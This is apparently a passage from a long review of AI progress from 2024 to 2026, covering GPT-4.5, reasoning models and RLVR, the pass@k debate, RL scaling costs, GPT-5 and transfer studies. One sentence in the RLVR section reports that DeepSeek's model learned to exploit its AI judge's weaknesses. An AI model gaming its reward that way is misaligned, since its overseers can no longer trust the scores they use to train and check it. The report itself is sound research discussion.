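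GPT-4.5 was very expensive. Developers paid $75 for each million tokens they sent to the model and $150 for each million it wrote (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model, cost $2.50 and $10. Summarising a 10,000-token document in 1,000 tokens would therefore have cost 90 cents with GPT-4.5 and 3.5 cents with GPT-4o.

The table gives OpenAI's own results for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already released.

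| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (a school mathematics contest) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance software jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

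GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every one of these tests. Its largest relative gain was in contest mathematics, and it also improved substantially in factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, the rate of invented answers fell from 61.8% for GPT-4o to 37.1% for GPT-4.5. But o3-mini scored far higher than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and software repair. People who compared answers side by side preferred GPT-4.5, which cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, in only 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the kind of question.

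The evaluation organisation METR tested an earlier version of the model and found that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people around 30 minutes. Its results fell between those of GPT-4o and o1. In the system card, the technical document released with the model, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" and that it did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Kahn reported that the company deleted the "not a frontier model" sentence within hours.

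Altman had warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks", but praised its conversation. Marcus called it "a nothing burger". Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had meant Orion to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the broad jump in ability people would have expected from that name. In a post quoted in Dow Jones' *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote that "everything is a little bit better" but in ways that were hard to point to.

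Critics understandably took GPT-4.5 as confirmation of the anonymous employees' accounts. It was late and costly, and its gains were weaker than planned, as they had described. It also compared poorly with the reasoning models, but this is weak evidence about whether larger pretraining still worked, because o3-mini had received extra training in reasoning and GPT-4.5 had not. GPT-4o is a better comparison, though OpenAI had changed the post-training and the model's design as well as its scale. On the published tests, GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, but not by enough to justify its price for most buyers.

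### Four explanations

A true limit of pretraining would explain why three companies ran into trouble at about the same time. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* quotes Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI, who also saw "a sort of saturated performance at the pre-training level". But nobody published a loss above the predicted curve. On OpenAI's podcast about GPT-4.5, one speaker still described predictable loss as a defining feature of the GPT approach, along with the tendency of lower loss to bring greater intelligence, which suggests that the forecast had not just failed badly.

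Some of the trouble came from the training runs. According to the Journal, OpenAI had carried out at least two large runs for Orion by December 2024, each lasting months, and had met new problems each time. Hu and Tong reported that power shortages had held up training, large runs were prone to hardware failures, and researchers might not know how good a model was until a run ended. Narayanan and colleagues added the difficulty of keeping a run going across several data centres. These problems explain delays better than weak results, though a troubled run can also produce a weaker model.

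A shortage of good data also explains some of the disappointing results. Two people told Bloomberg that Orion was weak at programming partly because there was too little code to train on. OpenAI also tried training Orion on synthetic data, meaning text written by earlier models, but employees said this made it too similar to those models.

The Chinchilla formula shows how a fixed supply of text would slow progress. With the constants corrected in 2024, three successive tenfold increases in compute, starting from Chinchilla, would lower the loss by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023 if developers divided each increase between parameters and text. If they had no new text and could only enlarge the model, the loss would fall by 0.045, 0.020 and 0.009. The first increase would help nearly as much as before, but the third would bring less than half the improvement. To developers this could look very much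 like a wall, although the model would still learn from new text if there were any.

Price could also have held back large models that performed well. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that by mid-2024 the largest model was no longer the most capable one at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than the larger Claude 3 Opus and cost a fifth as much. Developers were training smaller models for longer to save on running costs. Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, told Tech Brew that no chief information officer had ever asked him for a model with 10 trillion parameters instead of 8 trillion. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it was short of computing capacity and said it might not keep offering the model to developers.

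Later evidence suggests that larger models disappointed because of troubled training runs, scarce data and high prices rather than a true limit, though it does not show how much each contributed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss kept falling slowly through these years and then fell much faster from early 2026. The change came around the time of GPT-5.5, which The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes as the company's first new base model in over a year.

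## Late 2024 to mid-2025: reasoning models and the gains from reinforcement learning

The reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics because of a change in post-training. OpenAI previewed the first of them, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on questions from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and its score on the AIME mathematics contest would have placed it among the top 500 students in the United States. The model improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. This gave OpenAI two new ways to turn compute into better results when larger pretraining runs seemed to be producing smaller gains.

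OpenAI published few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published far more about its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025.

### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained the simpler model, R1-Zero, from that base using only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which was also the last stage of Olmo 3's training, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate.

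In each training step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the answers differ. A program then checks each answer by comparing the final result with the known one in mathematics, or by running tests on code. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and result in the required format, whether or not the reasoning makes sense.

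The training algorithm then compares the 16 answers to the same question. It gives each answer an "advantage":

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. It limits how much one step can change the model, and a penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

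If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, they have the same advantage and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 reinforcement learning steps, using about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Answers in which the model checked its work or tried another approach were presumably right more often, so training made that behaviour more common. Partway through training, the model suddenly began to write "wait" much more often when it went back over part of its reasoning.

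R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, a reward for sticking to one language, and training on general requests. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and reached the 96th percentile on Codeforces.

The gains were largest where DeepSeek had been able to supply rewards. Between two intermediate versions of R1, a round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%. R1 was not much better than DeepSeek's ordinary model at software engineering, because tests of such work run slowly and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on it. No program can reliably check the quality of writing. DeepSeek could use another model as the judge, but found that with longer training the model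 being trained learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. These results look more like improvement on particular tasks than a general rise in intelligence.

### How longer reasoning raises accuracy

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, so it can do very little computation on a hard problem if it has to answer at once. If it writes out its steps first, it can use the intermediate results in later steps and go back when something does not fit. In the earlier bookkeeping example, a model with 99% accuracy per step finished a 100-step job 37% of the time. If it made mistakes at the same rate but reread its work and corrected nine out of ten of them, it would finish 90% of the time.

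Another way to use compute is to have a model make several separate attempts at the same question. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME question 16 times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) uses OpenAI's charts to estimate how much each kind of compute improved scores. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised o1's score on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. OpenAI previewed o1's successor, o3, in December 2024 with a striking result on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, and its chart for o3 continues the reinforcement learning trend. On another version of the AIME, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold from the start of o1's training to the end of o3's. Better pretraining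 probably explains little of this gain, since o3 reportedly has the same base model as GPT-4o.

The two kinds of compute also work together. Ord found that reinforcement learning improved the first reasoning models somewhat even when their answers stayed the same length, but that most of the gain came from making much longer reasoning useful, about 30 times as long in one example.

### Does the training add ability?

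If a model usually fails at a problem but would solve it on the hundredth try, training that makes it succeed on the first try has made it more reliable. Whether the training has also made the model more able is harder to say. Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent try,

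pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2% of single tries has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256 tries, because the chance that all 256 fail is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.006. A correct answer among the 256 is little help to a user who cannot tell which one it is, but it shows that the model could produce the solution.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare open models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion to 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion), allowing up to 1,024 tries per problem. They used other models for programming and problems with pictures. With one try, the trained models were clearly better. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and usually moved ahead.

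The table tracks one 7-billion-parameter model during training on 2,000 mathematics problems. The last two columns cover similar problems that it was not trained on.

| Training steps | Practised, 1 try | Practised, 256 tries | New, 1 try | New, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
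| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can improve a model's results with one try per problem and worsen them with 256. For example, if a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of tries, training might raise the first to 60% and lower the second to zero. The average chance of success on a single try then rises from 2% to 30%, but the average chance of at least one success in 256 tries falls from 99% to 50%. Similarly, on the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23.

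With so many tries, a model could also reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The programming results showed the same crossover, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

On MATH500, an easier set of problems, however, the model in the table was still ahead of its base after 150 training steps. With 256 tries per problem, it solved 97.2% of the problems and the base solved 96.2%. It fell behind only with further training. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more training would change the result.

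The paper suggested that reinforcement learning was limited because a language model has far too many possible sentences to explore from scratch, so it tries mostly what pretraining has made likely. Programs that learned Go by reinforcement learning, by contrast, could start from random play and keep discovering better moves. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, did not have this problem. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers beat its base model however many tries each was given. But distillation needs a stronger teacher, so it cannot explain how the best model improves.

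### The replies

One reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), proposed changing the scoring so that a try counts as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It argued that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. The change in scoring is sensible for mathematics, but it is a weaker answer to the programming results, where lucky guesses hardly matter.

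Others argued that the training had been too short. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues held in their work on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) that longer training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reported that prolonged training improved the results of a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% in logic puzzles. These gains in average scores do not settle the dispute alone, because the model may already have been able to solve those problems occasionally.

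*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argued that a falling pass@256 does not mean the model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated chance of solving it within 256 is already nearly 100%. More practice on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and make it lose rare solutions to other problems. In their training run, accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% over the last 15 of 20 passes through the problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

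Chen and colleagues also looked for new abilities directly. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The newly solved problems may not reflect new abilities, because a model that solves a problem on 0.3% of tries will still fail 256 times in a row almost half the time. Their second experiment, which is more persuasive, trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight tries and penalised the wrong answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

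*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains the losses in a similar way. A model may settle on a wrong approach before it has produced a rare correct one during training. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, eight tries will all fail 85% of the time, leaving the algorithm no correct answer to reinforce.

Later work in 2026 mostly supports a milder version of Yue's conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had got wrong before training and right after it. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 tries. But in another run, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the researchers ignored formatting, which they considered a modest but real gain in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations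 and concluded that training changed which answers the models gave rather than how they represented errors in arithmetic.

This evidence suggests that RLVR mainly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable and sometimes adds a little new ability. Most of the experiments used mathematics problems and models that were far smaller than the leading ones and received much less training than OpenAI's o3, so the balance between these effects could be different in the leading models.

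The distinction also fails on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in five billion tries, so the solution is "within reach" only in a mathematical sense. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99.9%, the model succeeds nine times in ten, as in the bookkeeping example, and for anyone who needs the task done, that is a new ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that, in practice, reinforcement learning has allowed models to do tasks they could not have done before with any amount of inference compute.

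### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether reasoning models could still solve problems as they became harder. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 10 disks take 1,023. In the other puzzles, the solver had to swap rows of checkers, rearrange stacks of blocks, or get pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent was there too.

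The researchers chose puzzles partly because they distrusted the usual mathematics tests. Models scored lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people scored higher, which suggests that some of the 2024 problems were in the models' training data.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with the ordinary model V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, even when the ordinary models could spend the same number of tokens on repeated tries. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Yue's result, that enough tries always make up for the training. On large puzzles, all the models failed completely.

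Near the point of failure, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely changed the puzzle size at which they failed. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving skills and might be facing "fundamental barriers".

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, found a mistake in the design. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, yet Apple's team had counted every such attempt as a failure. Lawsen also objected to making models write out very long lists of moves. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they were nearly always right, though he ran too few trials for a firm figure.

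A third objection, that the models had reached their token limit, is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks. Lawsen acknowledged that most models had failed before 9 disks, which take only about 5,000 tokens, and suggested that the models were cutting long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

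A small, constant error rate can produce a sharp collapse without any special barrier to reasoning. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time and never corrects itself, it solves 73% of six-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and fewer than 1% of ten-disk puzzles. A later model with a lower error rate would fail in the same way on a larger puzzle. The puzzle size at which 2025 models failed is therefore poor evidence that their successors would stop improving.

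Some of Apple's results are harder to explain away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, which a constant error rate would not predict. It also failed the three-pair river puzzle after about four moves, although that version can be solved in only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few examples of larger river puzzles because these are rare on the web. If so, the models' skill depended heavily on practice with the particular puzzle, which is a real criticism of their general ability in mid-2025.

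### What the gains cost

Ord accepted that reinforcement learning had produced impressive gains, but argued that the companies could get them cheaply only once. He read OpenAI's charts as showing that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it reason for three times as long. A tenfold increase was inexpensive while reinforcement learning made up a tiny share of training costs.

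Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and the first round of reinforcement learning uses 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100, five and a half times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that in July 2025 its model Grok 4 already used equal compute for the two stages. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that after GPT-5 there might be only one more tenfold increase that added comparatively little to the total.

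He also estimated, more roughly, that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next through reinforcement learning alone would take about a million times as much compute. That jump had previously required about 100 times as much pretraining.

In an earlier essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord had suggested why the returns are so poor. A model late in pretraining can learn roughly 3 bits of information from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens or more before receiving feedback on whether the answer was right, which provides at most one bit. He guessed that the resulting gains would be deep but narrow, as with DeepMind's program that was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. He called these figures upper limits on learning. A bit indicating whether a proof works may also be more useful to a model than many bits about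 the wording of an internet comment.

That leaves longer reasoning, which the company has to pay for every time someone uses the model. Ord concluded that the field might have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart to calculate what each model cost per hour of human work it replaced. The chart compares spending with the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. At its most economical, o3 cost about $40 an hour, but at the limit of its ability, on tasks of about an hour and a half, it cost $350, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Ord called the results "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and probably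 too high.

Ryan Greenblatt replied in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, that the cost of running a model can grow because it does larger tasks or because it spends more per hour of work. If a model does a one-hour job for $5 and its successor does a four-hour job for $20, the cost per hour of work is unchanged and the model is still as cheap relative to a person. A developer can repeat that kind of progress indefinitely. If the successor needs $80 for the four-hour job, part of the progress has come from spending more per hour of work, which has to stop when the model costs more than a person.

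Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 had been of the affordable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The distinction is correct and important, and Ord had drawn a similar one by calculating cost per hour. But Greenblatt illustrated it with invented data, so his essay gives reason to doubt Ord's interpretation but does not refute it.

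Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, the model o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. A result that is at first too expensive to be useful may therefore be affordable a year or two later. Epoch AI cautioned that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small distilled models tend to do better on tests than in other work.

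It also cast doubt on the 10,000-fold figure, which Ord had taken from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers. In another study, at much smaller scale, a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still cheap.

Ord's arithmetic about training compute still holds in 2026, since reinforcement learning can grow from a small share of the total to a large one only once. But his conclusion also depended on pretraining having stalled, which stopped being true at OpenAI early in the year. Models such as GPT-6 Astra have since improved a great deal on some professional and scientific tasks. Their developers have changed the base models and the reinforcement learning together, and seldom disclose how much compute each stage used, so outsiders cannot tell whether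 the returns to reinforcement learning have fallen.

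## August to December 2025: the claim that models were better at tasks but no smarter

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 consisted of a fast model for ordinary questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a "router" that chose between them for each request. Sam Altman said that OpenAI could see "orders of magnitude more gains in front of us", according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a report from launch day.

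Many people had expected GPT-5 to be a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and most of them were disappointed. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, found that early testers with good track records mostly called the model an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no real difference in mathematical work, and the election forecaster Jesse Richardson did not find the model good at forecasting elections. Gary Marcus called the release "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

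Some of the complaints had little to do with ability. Within days, more than 4,000 users had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o because they preferred it. Later that month Altman said that the models had "already saturated the chat use case". EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025) treated this remark as a possible sign that language models were near their limits, but it could equally mean that ordinary conversation had become too easy to distinguish a good model from a better one.

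### Newport's car

Newport made the best-known case for a slowdown a week after the launch, in the New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it, which can make a Camry more useful but never turn it into a Ferrari. Pretraining on a larger scale had made GPT-4 much better than GPT-3, Newport wrote, but even bigger runs then began to disappoint, and engineers turned to post-training. Newport also cited Elon Musk's company xAI, which used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to pretrain Grok 3, failed to pull clearly ahead of its competitors, and turned to post-training for Grok 4.

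Newport accepted that GPT-5 was better at programming. One YouTube reviewer found that GPT-5 made a much better chess game with Pokémon as pieces than an earlier OpenAI model did, but that GPT-4o made a better birthday invitation. GPT-5's gains felt to Newport like a software update, whereas GPT-4's large improvement had been obvious without bar charts.

Marcus also told Newport that he did not hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones, although the newer models had higher benchmark scores. This was his impression rather than a survey finding, and firms can take a long time to reorganise their work around a new tool. Still, he was asking for the right kind of evidence, and some people who were much more optimistic about AI had noticed the same gap between test results and economic effects.

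Newport also described what to expect in the next few years if the sceptics were right. AI tools would make "steady but gradual advances", and many people would use them regularly for limited tasks such as looking things up or drafting a report. Programming and academia would change dramatically and a few professions, such as voice acting, might nearly disappear, but AI might not massively disrupt the job market. Talk of superintelligence might come to seem unserious. Marcus expected generative AI to be a $50 billion market, or perhaps $100 billion, and the technology analyst Ed Zitron said $50 billion.

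By late 2026 the forecast about programming looked good. Simon Willison wrote as early as January that the newest models could take on much harder coding problems. The forecast of gradual improvement looked much worse. Scores on some tests of professional and scientific work more than doubled between two successive OpenAI models in 2026, and OpenAI's pretraining, which Newport had described as faltering, sped up early in the year. The forecasts about jobs and revenue cover a longer period and depend on prices and customers as well as on what the models can do.

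### Three claims in one

"Better at tasks but no smarter" combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- The gains came from post-training. To check this, one needs to know what changed between two models, for instance how much compute each stage of training used, or whether both have the same base model.
- The gains are confined to the tasks that developers trained for. The natural test is to train a model in one field and examine it in others.
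- Newer models are no more efficient at learning unfamiliar things. Here researchers would have to give successive models the same new task and measure how much practice each one needs.

Post-training can teach habits that are useful in many fields, so Newport could not conclude that the gains were narrow just because they came from post-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to recheck its work by practising on problems with checkable answers, and rechecking also helps with reviewing a contract or making a diagnosis. Gains from pretraining can also be narrow, for example if a developer adds a trillion tokens of computer code and nothing else.

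A model can have broad ability without learning efficiently. A company could train a model separately for each of a thousand kinds of work, and it would be very widely useful even if it needed an enormous amount of practice to learn another kind.

### Where the gains of 2025 came from

Newport was mostly right about the source of the gains. Andrej Karpathy wrote in a review of the year, reposted as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), that companies had kept their models about the same size and run reinforcement learning for much longer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 was the first model in the GPT series to use less training compute than its predecessor. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ operations if OpenAI had kept to its pattern of a hundredfold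 increase per generation.

GPT-5 is poor evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped working, because OpenAI did not attempt one. Epoch AI attributed that choice to cost and time. Until late 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain. OpenAI also lacked time for the experiments needed to apply the new methods to a base model as large as GPT-4.5, with Anthropic ahead of it in programming. Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs once the cheap gains had run out.

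A sceptic could answer that OpenAI had already tried a much larger model, GPT-4.5, and retreated from it. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, disputed that GPT-4.5 was a failure of scaling. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models over eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. Tmychow extended their trend to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4.5 met or beat the prediction. This is suggestive, but OpenAI had two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to improve its data and methods, which should have put GPT-4.5 above a trend based on compute alone.

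GPT-5 was also roughly on trend in METR's estimates of time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. At that rate the horizon would double about every six and a half months. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) suggested that recent progress might be faster than the long-term trend. In November, METR put a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes and again called the result on trend, though its uncertainty range ran from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours.

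Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days before. He still became less confident that AI would soon automate its own research, because he had thought much faster progress that year was quite possible, and it hadn't happened. GPT-5 did not fall below the trend, but it disappointed some of the people who expected the most from AI.

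METR's figures do not answer the charge of narrowness, however. They come mostly from software tasks, which are the tasks companies were training for.

### Whether practice in mathematics helps elsewhere

The most direct evidence on whether gains are narrow comes from experiments that train a model in one field and test it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of each kind.

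| Tests | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Little reasoning (conversation, common sense, instructions) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Both versions had received only post-training, and only in mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved the model's scores in all three groups, while imitation lowered its score in the last group by more than half. The stage of training therefore does not determine how broad the gains are. Huan and colleagues found the same difference between the two methods among more than 20 reasoning models that other developers had released.

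The broad gain is less impressive when the tests are examined individually. About two thirds of the improvement in other reasoning came from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Base models often fail to give an answer in the required form, so some of that rise may come from better formatting. On HeadQA, a set of medical questions, the score rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%, and instruction following hardly improved.

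Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, were more pessimistic. They compared 18 open models on 16 tests with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere.

Individual models varied widely around those averages. A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 points in its own field and 24 outside. Six of the 18 models improved in fields they had not been trained in. Eight got worse even in the fields they had been trained in, which suggests that bad training recipes explain part of the poor result.

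In a controlled test, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on subjects that depend on knowledge. None of the copies improved significantly across the fields outside its own. Mathematics training helped with code, but neither mathematics nor code training helped with the tests of law, finance and medicine. The researchers think this is because mathematics and programming both proceed by strict steps, whereas legal questions require judgement about loosely connected facts. However, their starting model had already learned from the answers of DeepSeek's R1, so it may already have acquired any general habits that reinforcement learning would have taught it. When they repeated the mathematics training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points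 elsewhere.

Even between mathematics and code, gains do not transfer reliably. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved performance on puzzles but often made programming worse. Training on code helped on most other tests if the model could already follow instructions. After the same training, a base model kept so closely to the format of code that the graders had trouble extracting its answers to other questions.

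These studies are evidence against the claim that gains are confined to the trained tasks, since training in one field often helps in another. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that training helps most with similar kinds of reasoning and has a small or negative effect in law and medicine. The models studied were all far smaller than GPT-5. The leading companies also train their models in many fields at once, so poor transfer from mathematics to law matters less to them if they can find a way to train for law too.

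### One factor behind many tests

If gains were narrow, one might expect models to specialise, so that the best at mathematics would be mediocre at science or general knowledge. Researchers check for this with factor analysis, which measures how much of the variation in scores across many tests a single factor can explain. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The common factor, known as g, typically explains 40% to 60% of the differences in people's scores.

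The share is usually higher for language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. It also describes a study of only 29 models that found three separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

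Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores one factor explained, and whether that changed over time. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, it explained 90%. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Such a fall would be expected if Newport were right. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and random scores for so few models would often produce a common factor about as large. Models were also scoring near the maximum on some of the tests, which left little variation to explain. Krakauer acknowledged that four models were too few to confirm a second factor.

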